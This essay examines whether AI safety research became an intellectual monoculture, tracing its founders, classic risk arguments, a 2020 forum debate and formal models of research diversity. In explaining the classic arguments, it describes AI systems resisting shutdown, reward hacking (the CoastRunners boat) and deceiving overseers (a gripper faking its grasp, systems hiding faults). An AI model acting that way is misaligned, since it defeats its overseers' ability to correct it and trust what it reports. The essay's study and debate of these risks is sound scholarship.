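# Intellectual diversity in AI safety research: the monoculture claim and the influence of researchers' tools on their views

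## The founders of AI safety and the arguments they started with

AI safety is the field of research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A handful of people made its first arguments, chiefly the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Some members of the field have since worried that it grew into a monoculture, a field whose members have so much in common that they are likely to make the same mistakes. The main question here is whether it did. Two other questions depend on it: whether the tools that researchers bring from their training shape what they believe about AI, and whether the mix of people in the field affects which approaches anyone tries.

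### Where the field ends

The best-known part of AI safety is alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Other parts include testing systems for dangerous capabilities, hardening them against hostile inputs, and proposing rules for the companies that build them.

Researchers disagree about how much further the field extends. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, compare three definitions. The Safety Conception includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so work on algorithmic bias and privacy counts alongside work on AI-assisted terrorism. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field only or mainly to large-scale disasters from future systems. The Engineering Conception includes projects that apply the methods of safety engineering, such as listing hazards and estimating how likely each one is. It would exclude much philosophical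 work, including work on whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many researchers would agree with the Safety Conception if asked, but often speak and act according to the Catastrophic one.

The two philosophers want AI safety defined broadly. They argue that a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, the text it was trained on, and that a field that studies only the instructions misses the common cause. They also argue that a community reduces harm most when it ranks projects purely by how much harm each can be expected to prevent. This second argument seems weaker, because nobody can do the ranking without first judging how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, which is much of what the two camps disagree about.

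The field's border matters to the monoculture question because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, it shapes what researchers read, whom they work with and how they judge one another's work. It also partly determines the answer. If the field includes scholars of bias and privacy, many of its members never took Yudkowsky or Bostrom as a starting point, and the charge of monoculture is hard to sustain. The charge is more plausible against the narrower community concerned with advanced AI and catastrophe, which is what its members usually mean by "AI safety".

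### From the Singularity Institute to the machine-learning laboratories

Scientists raised the subject of AI safety well before anyone organised around it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 about the danger of machines whose purposes people had specified badly, and the statistician I. J. Good described runaway machine intelligence in 1965. The first dedicated institution was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, a public chronology. Its stated purpose at the time was to create a friendly, self-improving AI, but its founders soon gave more attention to the danger. Yudkowsky's 2001 technical manuscript, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, started from the question of whether creating such a mind would benefit the world at all. In 2013 the institute renamed itself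 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005. The following year the economist Robin Hanson started a blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's posts there became the basis for LessWrong, a discussion site that opened in 2009 and grew into one of the community's main meeting places. The investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were key funders in this period. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then brought the case for AI risk to a much larger public. People in the field call the arguments in that book and Yudkowsky's writings the classic arguments.

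Insiders could see how few people these arguments came from. The *Timeline of AI safety* quotes a 2013 MIRI blog post about the legal scholar Richard Posner, who had discussed the risks of advanced AI in a 2004 book. The post singled him out because he seemed to have worked independently of "the Bostrom-Yudkowsky tradition that dominates the topic today".

Many machine-learning researchers joined the field soon afterwards. OpenAI started in 2015 with support from Elon Musk and Sam Altman. In 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. That year Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which restated parts of the worry as problems engineers could work on with existing systems, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, made AI safety one of its focus areas. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory,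 also built up a safety team.

### The classic arguments

The first argument is that a system's intelligence and its final goal can vary almost independently, so a very capable system could in principle pursue nearly any aim, however trivial. Bostrom (2012) named this the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. His examples are an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi, or making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom argues that a sufficiently intelligent being would not necessarily discover what is morally right and act on it. Even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, a system could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not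 which ones people are likely to build, although Bostrom adds that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to make than one with human values.

Bostrom pairs it with a claim about means, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that very different agents would have reason to stay in existence, keep their present goals, become more capable and acquire resources, because these things are useful for nearly any goal. The standard example is a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a lecture from the previous year, Steve Omohundro reasoned that a robot plays no more chess once it is switched off, so it would rate being switched off as a very bad outcome and act to prevent it. Giving an agent a modest goal may not avoid the problem. Bostrom imagines an agent built to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use more resources to check the count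 again and again, as long as checking didn't use up anything it valued.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalled that members of his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to dispute the argument. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, argues that a chess program searches only among moves on a board, and that its goal has meaning only within that set of moves. More computing power will make the program better at chess, but it will never arrive at the idea of protecting its power supply, because that option is not among the moves it searches.

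This is right about chess programs, but it does not apply to the systems Omohundro had in mind, since he defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking actions in the world. The disagreement is therefore about how wide a range of actions a system can represent and choose among. Bostrom also limits the thesis more than its popular versions do. An agent that cannot gather resources efficiently with its technology, or that faces rivals of similar strength, may lose more than it gains by expanding.

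The argument about speed goes back to Good. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design better machines. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes how one AI creates a second, which creates a third, each better than the last at AI research and at everything else. Yudkowsky (2008) developed the idea in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* and compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out below a certain threshold and sustains itself above it.

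Whether an AI's self-improvement levels off depends on how much further improvement each gain makes possible. If each gain leads to another 0.9 times its size, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which levels off at ten times the first gain. If the ratio is 1.1, the total grows without limit. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) describe two opposing pressures on this ratio. Better AIs are better at improving AI, but the easiest improvements get used up first. They concede that the rate of improvement is hard to estimate, but give two reasons for expecting it to be high. The first is that software, on the view then common in the field, was what held AI back, so by the time somebody wrote the right program there might be enough hardware to run many fast copies. The second is that they see no reason for progress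 to stop naturally at human intelligence.

Even a figure above one means only that growth continues. Each round could still take a day or a decade, and a sudden jump, or discontinuity, requires short rounds. This point was contested from early on. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's long dispute over it ("foom" is slang for the jump). The researcher Ben Garfinkel later criticised the argument for treating two different jumps as one.

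The remaining argument is that a slightly wrong objective, pursued hard enough, can end badly. Understanding it takes a little background in machine learning, where a person chooses an objective function, a formula that scores what the program does. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers to raise the score, so nobody has to write the rules by hand as in ordinary programming. When the program learns by acting and getting feedback, the method is called reinforcement learning and the score is called the reward. People can seldom write a formula for what they really want, so they use a proxy objective, something measurable that usually goes along with it, as exam marks do with understanding.

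OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes AI safety researchers' favourite example of a badly chosen reward. OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and hit other boats, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without needing to finish the race. The program had learned to raise its score, as it was trained to do, but the score did not measure what the researchers wanted. Google DeepMind (2020) used the same case to show that extra rewards for intermediate steps, which researchers add to speed up learning, can change which behaviour scores best.

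The classic case needs several more steps to get from a boat going in circles to a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that human values are extremely complicated and that people cannot see this complexity by looking inward, so a written goal is likely to leave out something that matters. The case also draws on the other arguments, that a capable system would have reason to resist correction and that if capability jumps there may be no time to correct it anyway. CoastRunners is good evidence that proxies fail when a system optimizes them hard, but not for those further steps. Both sides proposed similar remedies. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that an AI might have to learn human values by watching people and asking them questions, and OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations and feedback, which it could test right away on a video game.

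People who agreed that AI safety mattered did not all agree on why. They could accept some of these arguments and reject others. For example, someone who expects slow, steady progress can still worry about proxies. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), written after a conference on advanced AI early that year, lists at least six serious, independent arguments for treating the subject as a priority, though the count is admittedly subjective.

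### Four meanings of monoculture

The best-known statement of the worry about monoculture is *Intellectual diversity in AI safety*, a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good using evidence and argument. According to the post, everyone in the field is more likely to make "correlated mistakes" if its intellectual pedigree is less varied. But pedigree can mean several things, and evidence about one may not be evidence about another.

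Monoculture can mean shared reading. The 2010 paper by Yudkowsky and colleagues ends by recommending six works: three by Bostrom and one each by Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Jason Matheny, who wrote on the economics of preventing human extinction. A newcomer who followed that list would have learned the subject from four people. The list is weak evidence of narrow taste, since there was not much else to recommend in 2010. But everyone in the field could easily have missed ideas that were absent from those six works.

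People can read the same things without sharing the same beliefs. Hanson is the clearest early example. He ran the blog on which Yudkowsky wrote and was a research associate of Bostrom's institute, yet he argued at book length against the sudden jump. Posner, by contrast, reached a conclusion partly similar to Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's without, as far as MIRI could tell, having taken it from either of them.

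Researchers in a field may also share methods for finding problems and deciding when they have solved one. *MIRI's Approach*, a post from the institute's 2015 fundraiser, explains that MIRI chose researchers for their skill in mathematics and computer science and looked for problems that would remain unsolved even with unlimited computing power. OpenAI's researchers, who shared MIRI's fear of badly specified objectives, trained a program and watched what it did. If everyone had worked as MIRI did, the field might have missed problems that show up only in experiments, while a field made up entirely of experimenters might miss dangers that no existing system is capable enough to display.

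Lastly, researchers share institutions such as funders, employers, training programmes and websites. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI in 2017. The two organisations worked in quite different ways, which counts against a monoculture of methods. But this variety would not have protected either of them if Open Philanthropy was wrong about which dangers deserved the money.

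## The 2020 dispute over whether the field was a monoculture

The forum post that called AI safety research a monoculture appeared on 22 July 2020, signed only with initials. A week earlier, a much more popular post on the same forum had made a similar charge against effective altruism as a whole, arguing that people who share values work together efficiently in the short run but are prone to blind spots. The post on AI safety drew only eight comments, but one was from Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and whose own career was a counterexample to the charge.

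### A reading list as the price of entry

The author began by saying that AI safety researchers seemed to think outsiders were not worth talking to until they had absorbed the basic premises, which the author summed up as "all of Superintelligence and some of Yudkowsky". The author partly sympathized, since nobody wants to explain yet again why people can't simply unplug a dangerous AI. But if newcomers must broadly accept the reading before anyone listens to them, the field will be more uniform than it needs to be.

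There is other evidence that many people in the field read the same things. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a speaker on MIRI's side described starting a reading group on the nearly finished draft of *Superintelligence*, with some of MIRI's workshop participants as members. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, said that *Superintelligence* first drew him into the area and that the same arguments had heavily influenced many others who moved into it. The stronger part of the author's claim is that newcomers had to agree with the book, and neither source shows this.

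The author then extended the claim to people who had read the classic arguments and rejected them. The author suggested that someone who first met the subject through the idea of a sudden jump in AI capability will think differently from someone who has never heard of that idea, and that it may colour their intuitions even if they decide it is wrong. This protects the claim against the reply that many researchers disagree with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but it also makes the claim hard to test, because no amount of disagreement would count against it. A test would need people who had thought about AI risk without meeting the classic arguments.

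The author suggested a similar approach, in which someone would ask machine-learning researchers, evolutionary biologists, economists or philosophers to think the problem through before learning the field's existing concepts. The author admitted that the idea was crude as it stood, since nobody teaches mathematics by explaining basic algebra and then asking the class to rederive the rest. More modestly, researchers could discuss their ideas with someone they respected who had not engaged with the field, or study well-informed critics to see whether they disagreed about fundamental assumptions.

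The author thought correlated mistakes were especially worrying in this subject because nobody has yet thought of all the ways AI could go. The author did not blame the few people who had recently drawn a fairly large group's attention to the issue, because without them there might have been no conversation at all.

The author also raised the objection that most fields do not reopen their foundations for each newcomer and seem better off for it. Biologists don't take seriously a colleague who quotes Lamarck, the French naturalist who thought animals pass on traits they acquire during life, and people who derive their own physics from scratch are usually cranks. The author answered that AI safety is pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its members have not yet agreed on its basic problems, methods and standards of success. It is much younger than biology and has fewer facts to test its claims against.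 Much of its progress came when somebody thought of a way AI could develop and wrote a persuasive blog post about it, and others added that possibility to their picture of the future.

This answer explains how a mistake might survive for a long time without an experiment to expose it. But the same shortage of tests makes it harder to tell whether an outsider's idea is good. The author also conceded that people without shared concepts find it harder to talk to each other, that many outside objections already have well-established answers, and that newcomers who skip earlier work will spend a lot of time reinventing it.

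### Garfinkel's two jumps

The author's main example of a mistake that had survived was one Garfinkel had identified. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) separated two hypotheses about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. In the first, "sudden emergence", AI systems remain mostly inconsequential for a long time and then jump to being extremely capable (*Sudden emergence*, in the online wiki Issawiki). In the second, "explosive aftermath", AI improves extremely rapidly to superintelligence after the first highly capable system appears, however that system came about. People often used "hard takeoff" without making clear which they meant (Issawiki, *Explosive aftermath*).

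Garfinkel complained that the classic arguments included a long defence of the second jump but simply assumed the first. He described the assumption to Lempel and colleagues as the "brain in a box" scenario, a term he borrowed from Yudkowsky. In this scenario, only narrow systems exist for some years, such as self-driving cars or programs that diagnose disease from images, and they don't change the world much. Then, over perhaps a day or a month, somebody goes from these to a single system about as clever as a person in most respects. The familiar argument for an intelligence explosion starts only at that point. Garfinkel could not remember anything in *Superintelligence* that directly addressed whether progress would happen this way or more smoothly.

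He thought it would probably be smoother. AI systems had been taking over human tasks a few at a time, and individual systems could likewise become gradually more general. If that continues, the first system that can do everything a person can will already be much better than people at most things. It will also arrive in a world full of other powerful systems, and there is no obvious reason it would far surpass them all.

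Lempel suggested that the jump might still happen if a narrow system were very good at programming AI, and so leapt to general intelligence. Garfinkel replied that applied science is made up of many tasks. Making better computer chips, for example, involves designing the chips, planning and building factories, and finding materials. Machines could take over a growing share of the work each year, with no single year in which science went from manual to automatic. Lempel also suggested that the explosion might start when one system contributed more to AI research than all the others combined. Garfinkel agreed that such a system might then extend its lead, but pointed out that it could only have got so far ahead if a large jump had already happened.

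This seems right, and it shows how much the second jump depends on the first, but not that the first won't happen. Garfinkel put the chance of something like the jump in the classic arguments at under 10 percent, and called the figure somewhat made up. He gave at least a one-in-three chance that economic and technological change would eventually become radically faster, but less than a 5 percent chance that, if it did, the transition would take two years or less.

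The difference matters for safety because gradual change gives people warning. Weaker systems would misbehave first, in less harmful ways, and researchers could test remedies on them. Lempel raised the standard objection that a really clever system would hide its faults until it no longer needed to. Garfinkel answered that less capable systems would probably have tried cruder deceptions before then. He gave the example of a simulated robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to be handling the object.

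Other researchers had reached similar conclusions. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says that large technological jumps are ordinarily quite unlikely, and calls the arguments that AGI would be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so". A post called *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also distinguishes progress that jumps from progress that is merely very fast. But Garfinkel did not settle the matter. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* answers his interview with 80 minutes of video, recorded for an AI safety reading group. Years later, *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* returned to the scenario. It concedes that very profitable technologies seldom have sudden breakthroughs that somebody could have made many years earlier, but offers exceptions such as a new shape of baseball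 bat in 2025. At least one reader still expected slower progress.

If this was an error, then, it was a missing premise, and some people in the field think that the premise is true.

### An insider finds the gap

According to the 2020 post, the episode showed that a weak argument had survived because too few people questioned their shared assumptions, and there were probably many more like it. But Garfinkel worked at the institute Bostrom founded, had come to the subject through Bostrom's book, and at first found its case quite convincing, yet he still criticised it in public. The interview appeared on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which had itself encouraged people to take up careers in AI safety. This suggests that the community was capable of examining its own beliefs.

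The timing reflects less well on the field, because the objections were available for years before they had much effect. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, where he answered readers' questions after the interview, Garfinkel agreed that Hanson and the researcher Katja Grace had written good critiques more than a decade earlier. Wei Dai, a regular writer on LessWrong, objected to a slide that seemed to imply nobody had noticed the problems, and pointed to several of his own posts. Garfinkel also thought that a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected steadier progress than MIRI did, had changed many minds. He saw no clear reason why somebody could not have written it in the mid-2000s.

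Garfinkel suspected that people had deferred too much to those they thought better informed. He added that they had often misread these people's views, since prominent members of the community were more uncertain and more optimistic than others supposed. He was still confused about what had gone wrong. Another participant in the discussion did not recognise the uniformity he described. This person recalled that by the middle of 2016 there was a MIRI view and a rival view associated with Christiano, and that neither was particularly prominent. But the participant did remember people deferring to others. They had pored over cryptic second-hand remarks, including a rumour that "people at OpenAI" expected advanced AI soon, when nobody was sure which people or how soon. The participant had also shared an office for months with colleagues whose views seemed badly wrong, without ever discussing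 those views with them.

These are only two people's memories, but they suggest an explanation that the post did not consider. A field can contain several views and still be slow to correct a mistake if people defer to a few authorities or avoid arguing with colleagues who disagree. Recruiting people with more varied backgrounds would not fix that unless they were also willing to argue with their colleagues.

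It is also unclear whether people who had not done the reading would have found the gap sooner. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that machine-learning researchers who rejected the classic arguments rarely wrote detailed rebuttals and relied more on a general suspicion, for instance that engineers have strong reasons to stop their technologies from doing harm, as they do with bridges. He thought this suspicion was reasonable, but it didn't identify which step in the argument was wrong. Garfinkel and Hanson both objected to a particular step, and both knew the arguments well.

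### Irving's case and what it can show

The first reply to the post disputed its premise. The commenter said that many active researchers, perhaps a majority, knew Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's views but only partly agreed with them, and gave as examples Stuart Russell, Dario Amodei, Christiano and the teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. The field might still lack diversity, but nobody had to share the founders' outlook to take part.

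The examples are good evidence that the field did not filter people by belief, because the people named were some of its best known. The commenter did not count researchers, though, so the examples are poor evidence for "a majority". Researchers who agree only in part can also still share an error, so which claims they keep matters more than whether they accept the whole argument. If they all reject the sudden jump but keep the claim that capable systems will resist being switched off, a flaw in that claim would mislead all of them.

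Irving replied that he had started working on AI safety before he read *Superintelligence*, although he already knew about MIRI and disliked its approach. He therefore doubted that the field was as much of a monoculture as the post suggested. When the author asked what it had been like to arrive with his own conclusions, Irving said the main difference was his tools and intuitions, especially a feel for numerical algorithms and for how things should work when every calculation contains some error.

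He then qualified his own example. He did not join in the recent criticism of the classic arguments. He thought many of the intuitions behind them, though not all, could be restated in a form he accepted, and that doing so was not particularly hard. He also said he had learned a great deal from the people he began working with, and there was never a long period when he had developed views of his own but had not yet spent months talking to Christiano.

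The second qualification makes him a weaker example of independence. He came to the subject without Bostrom's book, but he soon came under the influence of someone else at the centre of the field. The first qualification can support either side. If a person with different training examines the arguments and finds most of them sound after some repair, that is a reason to trust the arguments more, but it is a weaker reason if he was regularly talking with people who already took them seriously while he examined them.

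The author replied that people like Irving seemed rare, but admitted that this impression was subjective and could be very wrong. The author then asked Irving whether he had met many others. Irving said he had to some extent, because part of his job was to produce more of them. He said he had done the same at OpenAI, citing a paper that called for social scientists to join the field.

The exchange ended there, with neither of them able to say how common such people were. Irving's case shows that not everyone entered the field through the same reading, but the author had not claimed that everyone did. The dispute was about proportions, which one person's history can't settle. Irving and the author had probably also met different people, since someone who recruits from other disciplines will know more researchers from those disciplines than someone who spends time where everybody discusses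 *Superintelligence*.

Another exchange in Garfinkel's question thread shows that testimony can still rule out some explanations. The participant who remembered several competing views had suggested that opinion was moving away from MIRI because younger people with machine-learning backgrounds were joining. Rohin Shah, one of the people named, replied that he had been a doctoral student in programming languages, that Adam Gleave had worked on distributed systems, and that Christiano's doctorate was in theoretical computer science. He suspected that all of them had moved to machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach and thought the alternative would achieve more. The participant withdrew the explanation for their cases. For these researchers, the belief seems to have come before the tools, whereas Irving described his tools as shaping his intuitions.

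### MIRI as a central point of failure

A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum focused on institutions rather than beliefs. Its author complained that for a decade or more, MIRI had been the default place to donate or apply for anyone persuaded that AI safety mattered. Other groups seemed helpful but did not work solely on alignment. This made MIRI a central point of failure, meaning that if it failed, everything that depended on it would fail too. MIRI also kept some of its research secret and had not published detailed accounts of why its approaches failed, so other people could not check its conclusions or learn from its mistakes. It turned away applicants who were not good enough yet, and it was unclear where they could go to improve.

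The complaint about donors is overstated for the later part of that decade. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was eight times its grant to MIRI, so at least one very large donor had looked beyond MIRI. The point about secrecy is stronger. If a group doesn't explain its failures, others may repeat them, even if they share none of its beliefs.

The author also thought that the newer organisations, including Anthropic and Redwood Research, differed from MIRI but resembled one another, since they all pursued the kinds of approaches that interested Christiano. A commenter objected that MIRI's mathematical work was wildly different from Anthropic's attempts to understand the inner workings of existing models. The commenter added that broadly competent beginners could get funding to learn alignment research far more easily than the post implied. The author welcomed the news about funding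 and conceded "60%" of the objection about approaches, explaining that the contrast had been between Yudkowsky's approaches and Christiano's. That contrast is a milder charge than monoculture, since it allows for two groups with different methods.

More recently, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* framed the complaint as one about the whole community's separation from universities. Researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual community, leaving behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. On this account, even researchers who disagree about the classic arguments could share a weakness if they all work outside the institutions that would normally check their work.

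## Formal models of when diversity helps a research field

The 2020 post's worry about correlated mistakes has a simple mathematical form. Suppose we average n researchers' estimates of the same quantity, such as the year in which AI will match people at most jobs. The error variance, s², is the average squared error of a single researcher's estimate, so a larger variance means a less accurate researcher. The correlation, r, measures how closely two researchers' errors are related. It is 0 when one researcher's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 when everyone makes the same error.

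### Errors that do not average out

The variance of the total is ns² from the individual errors, plus rs² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of people. Taking an average divides the total by n, which divides its variance by n². This gives:

variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

If researchers' errors are independent, their correlation r is 0, and the average of a hundred estimates has a variance of 0.01s², a hundredth of one person's. If r is 0.3, the variance is s²(0.3 + 0.7/100), or 0.307s². Three independent researchers would get 0.333s², so the hundred are only slightly more accurate than three. Adding more researchers whose errors are equally correlated hardly helps, because the variance never falls below 0.3s².

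Part of each researcher's error comes from something the researchers share, such as a book they all read, and the rest is personal. Averaging their estimates cancels the personal part, since some people guess too high and others too low, but leaves the shared part unchanged.

Adding one outsider whose errors are independent can therefore reduce the variance more than adding another hundred insiders. Two hundred insiders have a variance of 0.3035s². Adding one equally accurate outsider to the original hundred can reduce it to about 0.235s², and even an outsider with four times the error variance can reduce it to about 0.285s². But these reductions depend on giving the outsider the right weight, which for the equally accurate one is nearly a quarter of the total. If all 101 people are weighted equally, the variance is 0.301s², hardly better than without the outsider.

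A monoculture does almost no harm if its members make only tiny errors. Chemists can safely agree about the boiling point of water because any of them could measure it. In a field with few tests, researchers can't easily tell whether their agreement comes from good evidence or a shared mistake. The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration. Estimating a real one for AI safety would require a long record of researchers' answers to questions that were later settled.

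### Dividing a field between two methods

Researchers also have to decide what to work on, and if they all make the same choice, other approaches go untried. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray photographs to rule out possible structures, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. They all agree that an individual chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays and never find the structure, because only model-building would have worked.

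Kitcher supposed that if n people use a method, its chance of success is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance it would have with unlimited people and k determines how quickly the chance approaches p as people join. Each new person raises the chance by less than the one before.

In an example with 20 chemists, p is 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for model-building, and k is 0.2 for both. Kitcher assumed, to keep the algebra simple, that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances. If all 20 use X-rays, the chance is 49 percent. The twentieth person adds only 0.2 of a percentage point, whereas the first person to build models would add 5.4 points. The best division is 11 people on X-rays and 9 on models, which raises the community's chance to about 69.5 percent, although the X-ray team's own chance falls by just under five points.

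Sometimes the whole field should work on one method. Kitcher's formula for the best number of people on the likelier method is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k, where N is the whole workforce, p₁ and p₂ are the two values of p, and ln is the natural logarithm. When ln p₁ − ln p₂ is at least kN, everyone should use the likelier method. Two chemists with the prospects in the example should both use X-rays, which gives a 16.5 percent chance of success, compared with 14.5 percent if they split up. By this reasoning, concentrating on one approach did less harm to AI safety when the field was a handful of people than it would now. Some methods also achieve little until a critical mass of people work on them. If the entire workforce is barely enough to exploit the better method, everyone should again work on it in Kitcher's model.

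The model-builders don't have to believe that model-building is more likely to succeed, so a field can have uniform beliefs and varied methods. Someone who considers only their own chance of being right has no reason to pursue the less likely idea, but they can have one if they also consider what everyone else is doing.

Kitcher showed that ambition can have the same effect. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. With all 20 chemists on X-rays, each has about a 2.5 percent chance of the prize, while someone who switches to models alone has a 5.4 percent chance. People stop switching when 14 are using X-rays and 6 are building models, which gives the community a 68 percent chance of finding the structure, nearly the best possible. Ambition doesn't have this effect if a method needs a minimum number of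 people, because someone who switches alone achieves nothing. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory director who moves a whole team to the other method. A large funder might do the same, or might remove the incentive to switch by rewarding only one approach.

The example depends on everyone recognising the right answer when a method finds it. That is reasonable for molecules, but researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field may not agree on what would count as success, so the minority could find the answer and fail to convince anyone else.

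### How quickly results should spread

Kitcher's chemists already know how promising each method is. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled communities whose members have to find out by trying them. He used a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, in which a gambler in front of two machines learns about each one only by playing it.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the set-up with doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug works half the time. The new one works 50.1 percent of the time, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 percent. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better. In every round, each doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug that seems better, then updates that belief by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they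 are in contact with. Doctors who use the old drug learn nothing about the new one, so if they all go back to the old drug, no more evidence arrives and they never correct the mistake.

This can easily happen when the drugs are so similar. Although the new drug is better, a batch of 1,000 patients will make it look worse than the old one about 46 percent of the time. If every doctor sees every result, a run of unlucky batches can lead them all to abandon the new drug at the same time. If the doctors stand in a ring and hear only from their two neighbours, misleading results spread slowly, and somebody is likely to keep testing the new drug long enough to show that it works. Zollman found that sparsely connected groups settled on the better option more often than fully connected ones, but took longer.

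Something similar happened in the study of peptic ulcers. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that does not show the relevant bacterium well. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. Decades passed before Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it, for which they won the 2005 Nobel Prize.

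Rosenstock and her co-authors reran Zollman's simulations over a wider range of conditions, with at least 10,000 trials for each. In groups of ten, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the better drug worked 51 percent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 percent. At that rate, only about one batch of results in twenty favors the worse drug, so the doctors reach the right answer however they communicate. Most of the benefit also disappeared in a larger community, even with drugs as similar as Zollman's. Among 100 doctors, the fully connected group was right in 99.12 percent of trials and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring was right every time but took 1,977 rounds.

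The effect was strongest with few researchers, little data in each round and options that were hard to tell apart. AI safety had few researchers and little data for much of its history, so it may once have been in this range. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody has a good idea which real communities match which models. They also think there are better remedies than hiding results from people who are already short of data. A community can include stubborn or exploratory researchers who keep testing an unpopular option, or it can demand more evidence before anyone drops an option.

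Too much stubbornness is also harmful. In Zollman's simulations, extreme starting beliefs kept a well-connected group from abandoning alternatives too early. But when a group with such beliefs was poorly connected, its members often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Disagreement helped when it lasted long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ended.

In all these models, people share results and everyone interprets them correctly. People in a real field also share opinions, such as the rumours about OpenAI that one participant in Garfinkel's question thread remembered studying. Sharing opinions seems worse than anything in the simulations, because an opinion can spread a mistake without the data needed to correct it.

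The right amount of contact may also depend on how people differ. In *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, Gomez and Lazer (2019) simulated agents that varied in either ability or knowledge. Mixing agents of different abilities worked best over both short and long periods. When agents differed in knowledge, clustering similar agents together worked better in the long run because it kept the community as a whole varied. If the result carries over to AI safety, which is far from certain, teams should mix people with different toolsets, while groups that have read different things should develop their ideas apart for a time. In a later review, Zollman (2025) described the relationship between network structure and belief as quite complex, with only a few general lessons.

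### Varied groups against the best individuals

The boldest claim for diversity comes from Hong and Page (2004), who found in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a team chosen at random from a varied pool of capable problem-solvers did better than a team of the best individuals. As the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explains, by diversity they meant differences in how people represent a problem and try to solve it, not necessarily differences of race, gender or age.

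The mathematician Abigail Thompson described their simulation in detail and repeated it. The simulation arranges 2,000 points in a circle and gives each a random value, and problem-solvers search for the highest. Each problem-solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, for example 12, 4 and 13. This one looks 12 points ahead, moves there if the value is higher, then looks 4 ahead, and so on until none of its steps leads to a higher value. There are 6,840 such lists. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* describes how team members take turns, each starting from the best point the team has reached so far. A team of ten random lists beat a team of the ten lists that did best alone.

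The lists Thompson published make the reason fairly clear. Her ten best problem-solvers had only ten different step lengths between them, because several used the same numbers in a different order. A sample team of ten randomly chosen problem-solvers had nineteen. A team gets stuck at a point only if no member's step leads anywhere higher. When the values are random, this happens at about one point in 11 for the best team and one in 20 for the random team. The best individuals were good for similar reasons, so most of them added little to what the first could do alone.

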